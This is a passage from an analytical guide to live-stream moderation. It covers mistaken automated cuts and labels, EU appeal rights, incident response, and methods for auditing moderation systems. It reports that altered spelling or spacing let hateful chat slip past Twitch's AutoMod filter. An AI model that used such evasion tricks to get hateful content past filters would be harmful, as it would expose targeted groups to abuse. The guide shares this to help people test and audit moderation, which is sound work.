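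Even the version proposed in 2025 asked for moderators to be "available at all times", but Ofcom's short description of it gives no number of moderators or response time. One moderator on a night shift, who could clear 80 alerts an hour, would fit that description.

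## After the decision: recordings, reasons and appeals

A moderator who reverses a wrong cut can restore the stream but can't bring back the viewers who have left. Suppose 10,000 people are watching when software cuts a stream by mistake, and half of those still waiting give up every five minutes. If the stream returns after five minutes, 5,000 people see the rest, but only 625 do if it returns after 20. A recording lets people watch what they missed, but they can't vote or ask questions, and they may already know how the event ended.

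### The Hugo Awards, September 2012

On 2 September 2012, fans who couldn't be in Chicago for the Hugo Awards, among the best-known prizes in science fiction, watched the ceremony on Ustream, a live video site. The organisers showed television clips, and then the writer Neil Gaiman came on stage to accept an award for a *Doctor Who* script. At 7:43 p.m. Pacific time, in the middle of his speech, software banned the channel for copyright infringement.

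SFcrowsnest's *Ustream disintegrates the Hugo Awards* reproduces the apology by Ustream's chief executive, Brad Hunstable. The software, from an outside company called Vobile, checked streams against material that copyright owners had uploaded. It correctly recognised the clips, but the studios had supplied them, according to The Register's *Sci-Fi fans blow stacks at copybot attacks* (2012), and the convention had permission to use them. A more accurate detector would have made the same mistake, because a picture doesn't show who has a licence to use it.

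Ustream kept a list of exempt channels, but it automatically added customers of its paid service. Paying for the service doesn't show that a user has permission to stream the material, so this rule exempts a paying pirate and leaves out a free user who has a licence.

The cut also came too late to protect the copyright in the clips. They had already finished playing, so viewers missed the speech. Even if the organisers had used the clips without permission, cutting the stream could only have stopped them from showing more.

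Hunstable wrote that his staff noticed the angry messages on Twitter almost immediately and tried to lift the ban, but could not do so before the ceremony ended. Online viewers therefore missed every award after Gaiman's, including best novelette. A week later, when the winners were already public, Ustream showed the whole ceremony without adverts and then made it available on demand, as the convention, Chicon 7, announced in *Ustream to Re-Broadcast 2012 Hugo Awards Ceremony Sunday at 7 p.m. CT* (2012).

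### The wrong label under a fire

A mistaken flag can mislead viewers even though the video keeps running. On 15 April 2019, several news organisations streamed the Notre-Dame cathedral fire in Paris live on YouTube. Under some of the streams, YouTube's software placed a panel titled "September 11 attacks", with a few lines from Encyclopaedia Britannica. YouTube had introduced these panels the year before to counter conspiracy theories.

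Nieman Lab (2019) found the panel under the streams of France 24, CBS News and NBC News, and objected that it seemed designed to suggest a terrorist attack. At the time, officials thought renovation work on the roof might have started the fire. YouTube admitted that its systems "sometimes make the wrong call" and turned off the panels for streams about the fire. BuzzFeed News saw them disappear one by one after several minutes, but by then people were already discussing them on Twitter.

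Removing the panel corrected the page for new viewers, but anyone who had already seen it and left could still believe that YouTube knew of a link to terrorism. YouTube explained itself to journalists, but a note under the video, where the panel had been, would have reached more of the people the panel had misled.

Bergen (2019), in *YouTube Served Notre-Dame Livestreams With Text About 9/11 Terrorism Attacks*, reports that the software mistook the smoke for footage from 2001. YouTube's statement didn't explain the trigger, and smoke can't account for every such error. Nieman Lab collected earlier complaints from users about the same 9/11 panel appearing under footage of a rocket launch, a fire in San Francisco, a stream of study music and home movies of New York from 1976. The San Francisco complaint dated from February, more than two months before the Paris fire, so YouTube could have learned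 from it that ordinary fires might trigger the panel.

Bergen notes that YouTube was showing tens of millions of panels a week. If it showed 20 million and one in 10,000 was wrong, there would be 2,000 mistakes a week, too many for anyone to anticipate. Bassey Etim, who used to run comment moderation at The New York Times, suggested that people check the top 100 stories in the world instead. That seems right for live news, where the largest audiences gather around a few events.

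### Deciding again about the recording

After an event ends, the operator has hours rather than seconds to decide what to do with the on-demand copy, and it may decide differently than it did live. The BBC kept Bob Vylan's Glastonbury set on its live stream but withheld the recording. Ustream cut off its live stream of the Hugo Awards but later showed the ceremony in full.

Wrongly withholding a recording usually harms viewers less than wrongly cutting a live event, because they can watch the recording the next day. An operator that weighs the expected harm of each choice can therefore withhold a recording on weaker evidence than it would need to cut the event. If showing a forbidden passage does 20 times as much harm as wrongly withholding the recording for an hour, a probability of about 5% that the recording contains such a passage is enough to withhold it.

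After the BAFTA awards in February 2026, the BBC left the recording up overnight because staff weren't sure that viewers could hear the slur in it. By this reasoning, their doubt was a good reason to take the recording down until somebody had checked. Screen Daily reports that the BBC has since promised to agree in advance who decides about problems at major live events, and to remind its teams when and how to take a programme off iPlayer.

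The low limit suits only a temporary withdrawal. Permanently removing a recording takes away a public record, so the operator should be much surer before doing it. By then it also has more information, including the speaker's explanation, the reaction of the people concerned, and any permission that the software couldn't see. The defaults below are suggestions.

| What happened live | What the review finds | On-demand copy |
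|---|---|---|
| The operator cut the stream | The content was allowed | Publish in full and mark where the live stream stopped |
| The operator cut the stream | A short passage broke the rules | Publish without the passage and mark the gap |
| The stream stayed up | A short passage broke the rules | Withdraw at once, then publish an edited version |
| The stream stayed up | Viewers disagree, but no rule forbids it | Publish in full, with a label if many people would want one |

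Whatever the public sees, the operator should keep a complete private copy. Without it, nobody can judge an appeal.

### "Free Palestine" at the BAFTAs

Viewers can read meaning into a cut even when the editor intended none. At the same BAFTA ceremony, the filmmaker Akinola Davies Jr won outstanding British debut for *My Father's Shadow* and spoke for about two minutes. In the second half of his speech, he addressed migrants and people facing occupation or genocide, and ended with "For Nigeria, for London, Congo, Sudan, free Palestine." The BBC's broadcast, two hours later, left out that half.

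The BBC said that it had to fit a three-hour event into two hours, that it had shortened other speeches too, and that BAFTA would put every winner's speech on YouTube. Amnesty UK called the decision "shameful", according to Arab News' *BBC slammed for 'shameful' cut to 'free Palestine' comment at BAFTA Awards* (2026). Posts quoted in The New Arab's *BBC cuts filmmaker's 'Free Palestine' remark from BAFTA speech* contrasted the removal of a political slogan with the racial slur that stayed in the programme. The production team had shortened the speech on purpose and left the slur in by accident.

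Davies was milder, accepting that the BBC had to make edits but telling Variety it was "a shame" to lose the end of the speech, according to The Journal's *British filmmaker speaks after ‘Free Palestine’ call was cut from the BBC*.

A rough calculation shows how people could reason correctly from the same broadcast and still draw such different conclusions. The editors removed one hour in three, so if they paid no attention to content, any passage had about a one in three chance of being cut. If they wanted the words gone, the chance was close to 100%. Seeing the cut should therefore roughly triple the odds that the motive was political. Someone who thought a political motive 10% likely beforehand should move to 25%, and someone who started at 50% should move to 75%.

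In a ruling published on 8 April, the BBC's Executive Complaints Unit found that the edit broke no editorial standards. It accepted that Davies was entitled to express his views and that the passage was cut for time. RTÉ reports that the content played no part, except that the editors considered the passage outside the main focus of the event.

That exception makes the BBC's account more plausible, since an editor cutting for length is more likely to remove a passage off the main subject. It also means the edit was not neutral in effect, because an editor who keeps thanks to the cast and removes remarks about the world will remove politics more often than anything else, even without favouring a side. The ruling is therefore a better answer to the charge of bias against Palestinians than to the complaint that political speech had less chance of reaching viewers.

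The BBC could easily have reduced the suspicion with a caption where the speech broke off, telling viewers where to find the full version. That would have made clear that it wasn't trying to hide the words. Its explanation to the trade press reached mainly people who already knew about the row.

### What EU law requires

The BBC edited its own programme, but platforms can restrict what other people broadcast. Article 17 of the European Union's Digital Services Act (Council of the EU, 2022) requires a service that hosts users' content to give the person affected its reasons when it removes or demotes something, restricts payments, or suspends an account because the content is illegal or breaks the service's terms.

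The statement must set out

- what the platform has done, and for how long where that applies;
- the facts it relied on;
- whether it used automated means to find the content or to make the decision;
- the law or the term that it applied, and why the content breaks it;
- how the user can contest the decision.

Users can complain through the platform free of charge for at least six months after the decision. The platform must reverse a mistaken decision without undue delay, and qualified staff must supervise complaints rather than leave them to software alone. Users who disagree with the result can go to court or to a certified outside body, whose decision doesn't bind the platform. Small companies don't have to offer the complaints system but still have to give reasons for their decisions.

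Two kinds of flag seem to fall outside these rules. Article 17 doesn't mention panels or warnings that leave the video fully visible, so a French broadcaster in the Notre-Dame case might have had no right to a statement of reasons. It does cover restrictions on payments, but only when the platform considers the content illegal or against its own terms. Twitch could argue that withholding an advert because a brand dislikes the subject doesn't meet that condition.

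### When the event is over

These rights are weak during live events because they don't guarantee a fast enough response. The platform has to send its reasons no later than the day of the restriction, so a statement that arrives three hours after a cut can be on time. The law requires platforms to handle complaints promptly but sets no limit in hours. Ustream's own staff wanted to restore the ceremony and failed, so a formal complaint would hardly have been quicker.

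An appeal can still restore the recording and the income, and remove the penalty from the streamer's account. Removing the penalty matters most on services where old penalties make new ones harsher. Appeal results also go into the yearly reports that larger platforms must publish under Article 15, which include how many decisions they reversed and indicators of how often their software makes mistakes. But a streamer whose concert is over has less reason to complain than one whose video is still blocked, so a low number of reversals for live streams may mean only that few people thought an appeal was worth the trouble.

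News organisations have a stronger right under Article 18 of the European Union's Media Freedom Act. The largest platforms must send a recognised media provider their reasons and give it 24 hours to reply before they suspend its content or reduce its visibility for breaking their terms. To qualify, the provider must declare, among other things, that it is editorially independent, answers to a regulator or a recognised standards scheme, and doesn't publish AI-generated content without human review.

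Few live broadcasts last 24 hours, so in practice a platform that objects to a news stream under its own terms would have to let the event finish, and the dispute would be about the recording. The platform can shorten the wait in a crisis, and it doesn't have to wait at all when it acts under its duties on illegal content, the protection of minors or major risks to society.

This protection would not clearly have covered either of the earlier mistakes. A platform could treat a copyright match as illegal content, and a science fiction convention would struggle to qualify as a media provider. The Notre-Dame panel didn't suspend or hide anything.

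ALIA, Luxembourg's media regulator, says providers have been able to use these safeguards since August 2025, but stresses that platforms can still remove content. The European Commission's *Guidelines under Article 18 of the European Media Freedom Act (EMFA)* (2026) explain how platforms should let providers make the declaration. The European Broadcasting Union welcomed the guidelines but warned that major platforms were still delaying compliance, according to Digital Watch's *EMFA guidance sets expectations for Big Tech media protections*.

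### The first hour

Formal appeals come too late for most live events, so the operator has to find its own mistakes quickly. The times in this procedure are suggestions, counted from the cut or flag.

| Minutes | Step | What the operator does |
|---|---|---|
| 0–2 | Log | The software saves the footage around the moment, the score, the rule, the action, the audience size and who or what decided |
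| 2–10 | Review | Somebody who didn't make the decision checks what happened, and then whether the rule covers it |
| 10–15 | Restore or remove | The reviewer restores the stream or confirms the cut, and settles the on-demand copy for now |
| 15–30 | Explain | The operator writes to the streamer and puts a short notice where the audience was watching |
| 30–60 | Correct | Staff stop the same error from recurring during the event and look for other streams it has affected |

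If the event is still running, the operator must review the cut ahead of other cases. In the example of 10,000 viewers, restoring the stream at minute 15 would bring back 1,250 of them, compared with about 7,600 at minute two. The log should therefore be created automatically, and the software should keep recording the incoming feed after a cut so the reviewer can see what is happening now. The operator also has to rehearse restoring a stream. Ustream's staff knew of their mistake almost at once but couldn't lift the ban in time.

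The reviewer should ask separately whether the software recognised the content correctly and whether the rule applied to it, because the remedies differ. At the Hugo Awards, the software recognised the clips but had no record of the permission to use them. With the Notre-Dame streams, it misidentified the subject. A reviewer who records both as "false alarm" gives engineers little information about what to fix.

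No large platform can have people check every suspended stream. Spending 45 seconds on each live session that TikTok suspended in the last quarter of 2025 would take about 240 people working at all times, not counting breaks or the need for many languages. Platforms should first check streams with large audiences, streams whose hosts object at once, and streams of scheduled events. The rest can wait for an ordinary appeal.

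The explanation to the streamer should give the exact moment and the rule at issue, so they can answer with evidence such as a licence. It needn't reveal the threshold, because that would mostly help people trying to evade the system. The notice to viewers should describe what the operator did, not the speaker's character or beliefs. Bob Vylan's legal action against the BBC concerned the labels the BBC had used.

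Corrections in the first hour should be narrow and easy to reverse. YouTube switched off the panels only for streams about the fire, which was quick and sensible, though the same error could still affect streams about other fires. Ustream suspended Vobile's system altogether while it adjusted the settings, which protected legitimate broadcasters but left copyright owners without the check. Ustream could instead have exempted channels that showed they had permission, whether or not they paid.

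The staff making the correction should wait more than an hour before setting a new threshold, because they have just heard from an angry streamer with a large following but from nobody about the violations the old threshold caught.

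## Testing whether the system decides well

Complaints reveal only some of a system's mistakes, because streamers protest when it cuts them off but few viewers report what it wrongly lets through. A tester can measure both kinds of error by running the system on cases whose right answers are already known.

### An audit of Twitch's chat filter

*Silencing Empowerment, Allowing Bigotry* (Shukla, Chong and colleagues, 2025) audited AutoMod, the Twitch tool that holds back chat messages until a moderator allows them. The audit covered only written chat in English. Twitch uses separate software to check what streamers say and show, which the researchers left for future work.

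The team opened streams that no outsider could see and set AutoMod's four filters against discrimination to their strictest level. One automated account posted messages, a second recorded those that appeared in the chat, and a third received Twitch's notice of each message that AutoMod held. Some messages, most containing slurs, reached neither the second nor the third account, so Twitch probably blocks them before AutoMod runs. Twitch kept banning the accounts, so the team had to create 30. In December 2024 and January 2025, the team sent about 300,000 messages, including more than 107,000 comments from four research collections.

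| Collection | Contents | Hateful messages blocked | Harmless messages let through |
|---|---|---|---|
| SBIC | Real social media posts | 19% | 91% |
| DynaHate | Messages written to fool hate-speech software | 41% | 59% |
| ToxiGen | Indirect hatred written by a language model | 7% | 98% |
| IHC | Real tweets expressing hatred indirectly | 6% | 97% |
| Overall | | 22% | 84% |

AutoMod missed 78% of the hateful messages overall and 94% in the collection where it did worst. On the indirect tweets, its strictest setting blocked 6.4%, barely more than the 5.3% it blocked at the mildest active level.

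AutoMod was 73% accurate on the real social media posts. Three in four of those posts were harmless, so a filter that blocked nothing would have been 75% accurate.

Much of the result comes from AutoMod reacting to single offensive words. The researchers took 110 hateful messages without slurs that AutoMod had let through and replaced the name of the targeted group with a slur for it. AutoMod then blocked all 110. The researchers also had a language model write educational or empowering sentences around 20 sensitive phrases, a use that Twitch's guidelines allow when the intent is clear. AutoMod blocked 89.5% of these sentences at its middle setting and 98.5% at its strictest. Because every sentence was built around a sensitive phrase, these rates don't measure how often AutoMod blocks ordinary harmless chat.

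The filter is easy to evade. When the team changed the spelling or spacing of 50 offensive phrases, the share AutoMod blocked fell from 100% to as little as 4%, depending on the change. It still caught the N-word after every change except spelling it backwards.

AutoMod also ignored the rest of the conversation. It blocked 35 of 100 hateful messages, and the same 35 when the researchers mixed in 100 harmless ones.

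Better tools than AutoMod existed at the time. The researchers gave seven openly available language models Twitch's guidelines and a sample of 10,000 messages. The models caught between 72% and 86% of the hateful messages, while AutoMod caught 24%. Large models cost more to run on a busy chat, but the smallest of the seven was small enough that cost alone is a weak reason not to use it.

The tests are nearly two years old, so Twitch may have improved AutoMod since then. Some labels are also uncertain, because the team picked the ToxiGen messages partly by another classifier's score. But Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues (2025) found similar mistakes when they sent five million queries to five commercial moderation services for *Lost in Moderation*. The services missed coded hatred and blocked reclaimed slurs and replies that argued against hate.

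### Measures that suit live decisions

Such gaps can be hard to see in platforms' own reports. *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms* (Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci, 2026) examines the first reports under the EU's standard template, for the second half of 2025. Facebook reported 100% accuracy for its automated moderation but only 52% recall. YouTube reported 98.9% accuracy and 0.15% recall, though its recall is so low that YouTube may have calculated it differently.

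TikTok's accuracy was 91.8%, down from the 99.2% that TikTok's *Digital Services Act* (2025) reported for the previous six months. The drop more likely reflects a change of definition than a collapse in quality. Neither figure measures how much forbidden content was broadcast live.

#### What viewers saw before the cut

Cao, Ding and colleagues (2026) propose a better measure in *Budgeted Safety Verification for Streaming Video Generation*. Their measure, exposure, is the number of harmful frames viewers see before a safeguard acts. They studied AI-generated video shown piece by piece as it is made, which leaves a safeguard as little time as a live feed does. Without a safeguard, the test streams showed an average of 46.25 harmful frames out of 81. A video model that checked every piece reduced this to 0.91. When a lightweight detector called the video model only for suspicious pieces, exposure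 was 2.35 frames, but the video model examined only a fifteenth as many harmless frames.

A system that stopped every stream immediately would have zero exposure, so the researchers also reported what share of harmless streams each method interrupted. The full check interrupted 1.8% and the lighter one 0.4%.

On a platform, audience size matters too. A forbidden stream with 20,000 viewers that stays up for 40 seconds adds about 13,300 viewer-minutes, while one with ten viewers that stays up for half an hour, 45 times as long, adds only 300.

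Acting early makes a large difference to this measure. *Filtering Offensive Content Changes Its Visibility but Not User Behavior* (2026) describes two randomised trials on Nextdoor, a social network for neighbours. Filtering comments after somebody had reported them reduced views of offensive content by 12%, while scoring posts and comments as soon as users wrote them reduced views of offensive posts by 95%. Accuracy doesn't reflect that difference, because a correct decision counts the same whether it comes before or after people see the post.

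An operator that counts only the violations it caught will underestimate how often people watch content that breaks the rules. It should draw random moments of viewing and have people judge them. YouTube's *Building greater transparency and accountability with the Violative View Rate* describes a similar estimate, based on a sample of videos that reviewers check. In the last quarter of 2020, 16 to 18 of every 10,000 views were of videos that broke the rules. Rule changes also affect the estimate, so an outsider should compare only periods with the same rules. Stricter rules on gambling raised it slightly in 2025, according to Google's *YouTube Community Guidelines enforcement visible changes*.

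#### The slow end

A system's average response time can improve as the system gets worse if the average leaves out the violations it misses. Suppose a platform stops 90 of 100 violations after 20 seconds, stops five after ten minutes and misses five. Its average over the 95 it caught is about 51 seconds. If it also missed the five slow ones, the average would fall to 20 seconds. *Event Detection in Videos* (2026) averages delay over correctly detected events only.

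The operator should instead count a missed violation as lasting until the stream ends, and publish the time by which it had stopped 95% of all violations. That time is ten minutes in the first case, while in the second the platform never reaches 95%. The median would not show this difference, because it is 20 seconds in both cases.

#### Wrong cuts per thousand stream-hours

A false-alarm rate per clip means little to a streamer. *Detect Early, Escalate Rarely* (2026) proves that if a detector is held to a given false-alarm rate at each check, its rate over the whole video can be higher but never lower. Converting every figure to false alarms per thousand hours of streaming makes systems comparable. The second and third rows use rates from earlier examples.

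| Rate as first stated | Wrong cuts per thousand stream-hours, if every false alarm cuts the stream |
|---|---|
| 0.1 false alarms per minute of video | 6,000 |
| One allowed five-second clip in 1,000 | 720 |
| One false alarm per million seconds | 3.6 |

The first rate comes from the *Draft ActEV SRL Eval Plan 2024* (2024) by NIST, the American standards agency. The plan sets out a contest for software that finds activities in surveillance video, and measures how many events each system misses at that rate. The rate suits a person reviewing alarms, but software that cut streams by itself would interrupt each one every ten minutes.

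The count must include streamers who never appealed, so reviewers should check a random sample of all cuts.

#### Languages and groups

An average error rate can hide poor results for a minority of users. If software makes one wrong cut per thousand hours in a language that accounts for 95% of streaming, and 15 per thousand hours in a language that accounts for the other 5%, the overall rate is only 1.7 per thousand hours.

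EU law requires the largest platforms to report the accuracy of their automated moderation in each of the EU's 24 official languages. Trujillo and colleagues found that only Facebook and Instagram covered all 24. X covered seven and Pinterest covered none. Snapchat, TikTok and YouTube reported by country instead, which would count a Polish speaker in Ireland under Ireland. The requirement doesn't cover Arabic, in which one of TikTok's speech models got nearly half the words wrong.

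Testers should also measure recall separately for each group under attack. With only the matching filter switched on, AutoMod caught 19% of misogynistic messages and 10.6% of those attacking disabled people.

### Scoring disputed cases

These measures need a list of right answers. If a disputed joke or slogan has only one label, a system can score well by always giving the most popular answer.

*When Agreement Hides Disagreement* (2026) found this problem in tests of AI judges that rated summaries of computer code. When human raters disagreed, comparing the AI with one pooled label often made it appear to match or beat people. Leaving out the hard cases is no better. *Evaluating Criterion-Conditioned Behaviour of Large Language Models in Content Moderation* (2026) excludes examples from one of its agreement scores if most annotators chose "uncertain" or no answer had a clear lead, so that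 score covers only clear cases.

*Rethinking Ground Truth* (2026) scores a model against people's shared answer when they agree. When they disagree, it measures how far the model's probabilities are from the spread of human answers.

In the earlier example, 27 of 100 viewers wanted a joke cut. If one model gives a 5% chance that a viewer would object and another gives 30%, both match the majority, because both predict that most viewers would keep the joke. The Brier score distinguishes them by squaring the gap between forecast and outcome, which gives 0.048 for the first model and 0.0009 for the second, and lower is better. In the study's results for one family of models, the medium-sized model matched or beat the largest in five of six comparisons on disputed cases, so an operator can't assume that a bigger model predicts disagreement better.

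A tester can also add the model to a panel of human judges and see whether disagreement rises. *AltRA-Test* (2026) gives the formula. If two people disagree in a share D of cases, and the model and a person disagree in a share M, a panel of k members that includes the model has an average disagreement of

D + (2/k) × (M − D).

If two people disagree 30% of the time (D) and the model disagrees with a person 50% of the time (M), the average disagreement between pairs is 38% in a panel of five that includes the model, and 34% in a panel of ten. The model disagrees with people equally often in both panels, but it belongs to a smaller share of the pairs in the larger one. Testers should therefore divide the increase over D by 2/k, where k is the panel size including the model, before comparing panels of different sizes.

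These scores suit warning labels. For decisions to cut a stream, the operator should compare the system's decisions with reviewers' later rulings, and check both what the system did and which rule it applied. In *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?*, two models that disagreed about posts on the social network Bluesky also tended to cite different parts of the network's policy. One often classed posts as pornography when the other classed them as sexual or figurative.

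Testers and platforms should agree on the correct decision for each case, or record that they disagree, before the test begins. The European Commission published results of a "mystery shopping" exercise, in which outside organisations reported hate speech to platforms and timed the response. Every platform except X considered a significant share of the cases disputed or mistaken, and many of the mistakes seem to have come from reporters using the wrong channel. The target was to review at least half the reports within 24 hours, so a platform could meet it even if every live event in the sample had ended before the review.

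### Swapping the speaker's side

A system can match the spread of opinion and still favour one side. The operator tests for this with pairs of clips that differ only in whose side the speaker is on. For example, a crowd might chant for the death of one army in the first clip and of the opposing army in the second. If a rule covers chants for the death of any institution, the system should take the same action on both clips.

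People from both sides should confirm beforehand that the two versions in each pair are equivalent. The same performers should record both at the same volume, or the software may react to differences in sound instead of politics. Testers should then shuffle the clips so that the two versions don't appear together, and give the two versions to different human reviewers.

Comparing the total number of cuts on each side is not enough, because opposite errors can cancel out. Suppose the system treats 180 of 200 pairs alike and 20 differently. If it had no lean, it would be harsher to each side in about ten of the 20. If it is harsher to the same side in 17, a system with no lean would produce a split at least that uneven only about one time in 400. An even split would rule out a large lean, but one pair in ten would still have been treated inconsistently.

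Some content has no fair mirror image. A slur against a persecuted minority may have no equivalent for the majority, and "From the river to the sea" has a history that an invented counterpart would lack. An operator that gives priority to how the targeted group understands the content would also expect different results for the two versions. The test therefore works best for content-neutral rules. For other rules, the operator should write down beforehand which differences it intends.

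A model's instructions can give it a political lean it didn't have before. *Ideology-Based LLMs for Content Moderation* (2025) found that telling language models to adopt political personas consistently and predictably shifted the views they expressed. Engineers should therefore repeat the side-swap test whenever they rewrite the model's instructions.

### Repeated and slightly altered cases

A system that gets a case right once may get it wrong the next time. Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) measured this in *Humanity's First Exam* with 544 questions that are easy for people, such as counting the mugs in a picture. The questions form 136 families, each with one original and three close variants. Every model answered each question six times.

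The researchers then calculated the chance that four answers drawn from the six would all be right. A model that was right all six times scores 100% on that question, but one that was right five times scores 33%, because five of the 15 possible sets of four leave out the wrong answer. The family's score is the product of its four question scores.

| Model | Right on a single try | Right on all 16 answers in a family |
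|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 92.4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 80.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 73.7% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2% | 63.0% |

The five best models averaged 85.8% on the strict measure, although each answered correctly at least 95% of the time on a single try. Across all 18 models, about half the shortfall came from questions a model always got wrong, and the other half from questions it got right only sometimes.

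When one of the top 12 models failed on a family of question versions, in most cases it only ever got one version wrong, so a tester who tried a single version would usually have missed the weakness. More reasoning time also doesn't reliably improve performance on video. It raised Gemini 4 Carbon's strict score from 55.1% to 97.5% on mathematical and rule-following tasks, but only from 66.8% to 69.9% on visual ones.

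These were puzzles, and Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least one model had failed, so the rates don't carry over to moderation. An operator can still use the method by taking a clip with an agreed answer and making three variants, for example with a noisier crowd, a different accent and a tighter camera angle. It can then run all four versions four times each and count the clip as passed only if all 16 decisions are right.

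AutoMod would have scored well on a test that only repeated the same messages. Its decisions stayed the same when the researchers changed the order of the messages, but a few extra spaces could get a message past it.

### Silent running

Tests on prepared clips cover only situations the testers thought of, so the operator can also run new software on real streams before allowing it to cut anything. In this stage, called shadow mode, the software logs what it would have done while the existing system keeps making the decisions. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) puts shadow mode after tests on recordings and simulations and before a limited release. Full release follows only once engineers have tested how to reverse it.

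In *Governed Capability Evolution* (2026), a study of software updates for robots, isolated tests found 60% of the detected faults and silent running found the other 40%. One kind of fault appeared only under live timing. A moderation system could have similar faults, for example if alerts arrive out of order when many streams start at once.

*Mechanizing the User's Eye* (2026) describes a monitor in everyday use that looks for faults in an AI agent's output. On its first day of silent running, it mistook a repeated star-rating field for a fault. The developers corrected the rule the same day, and the monitor raised no alarms during the 26-day trial that followed. A trial without alarms is weak evidence that a monitor missed nothing, so an operator testing a stream monitor also needs to plant violations and have people check a sample of streams that raised no alarm.

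The length of the trial depends on the rate of wrong cuts the operator wants to rule out. If a system makes no wrong cuts in N stream-hours, the operator can be 95% confident that the true rate is below 3/N per hour. To show that the system makes fewer than one wrong cut per thousand stream-hours, the operator therefore needs at least 3,000 hours without one. A platform with 7,200 simultaneous streams, like Kick, collects those hours in 25 minutes, though it should run the trial for weeks to include nights, weekends and major events. A broadcaster with 20 live hours a week would need almost three years, so it has to rely on recordings and rehearsals.

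If the software on trial detects someone in danger, a moderator should see the alert at once, even if other alerts stay hidden during the trial.

In a limited release, the software makes real decisions for some viewers, as in TikTok's traffic tests. *MatchLM2Lite* (2026) describes a two-week trial on 10% of a short-video platform's traffic. Software that recognises copied videos reduced their share of views by 2.5%, without a significant change in the time people spent on the platform.

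### Rehearsing with staff

Running the system silently tests the software but not the people who have to act on its alarms. To test them, a broadcaster can play a recorded programme containing a planted incident through the control room, and a platform can put test alerts in its reviewers' queue. Both can base these tests on past failures.

| Planted event | What to measure | Where it went wrong |
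|---|---|---|
| Two forbidden words ten minutes apart | Whether the team finds both | BAFTA awards, 2026 |
| A chant that the rules say to cut | Seconds to the cut, and whether staff wait for permission | Glastonbury, 2025 |
| A car chase in which the driver gets out | Seconds to the wide shot | Fox News, 2012 |
| An urgent alert that the first moderator leaves unanswered | Seconds until somebody else takes it | Perez Hilton's stream, 2026 |
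| A wrong cut | Minutes until viewers have the stream back | Hugo Awards, 2012 |

Staff who expect a drill will react faster than usual, so some drills should be unannounced. Most drills can use actors and placeholder words, and nobody should have to watch real footage of self-harm as a test. The team should record the slowest response as well as the typical one, and repeat the drill with the night shift.

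### A checklist for an outside judge

A regulator, auditor or journalist will rarely get everything in the list below. The most valuable item is permission to run their own test. Shukla and colleagues broke Twitch's terms of service by posting hateful messages, and relied on an American court case that they say protects such research.

An outside evaluator should also ask when the operator last repeated its tests. *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues* (2025) found that AI companies' moderation changed over time without documentation, so last year's results may not apply to the current system.

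| Ask for | Be wary if |
|---|---|
| The written rules, with the date of each change | Staff explain a decision by a rule that isn't written down |
| Viewer-minutes of forbidden content shown before action, estimated from random viewing | The figure counts only violations that the operator caught |
| The time by which the operator had stopped 95% of violations | It gives an average or a median, or leaves out misses |
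| Wrong cuts per thousand stream-hours | It counts only successful appeals |
| Both error rates for each language and targeted group | It reports by country, or combines live streams with recordings |
| Disputed test cases, with the spread of human answers | Every case has a single label, or the disputed ones are missing |
| Side-swap results, including which side got harsher treatment | It gives only the total number of cuts on each side |
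| Results for repeated and altered clips | It ran each clip once |
| The log of silent running, with the faults it revealed | The trial found no faults and included no planted violations |
| The dates and slowest times of staff drills | Nobody has practised restoring a stream |
| The current version of the model and its instructions | Either has changed since the last test |
| Access for an independent test with new clips | The operator chooses all the clips |
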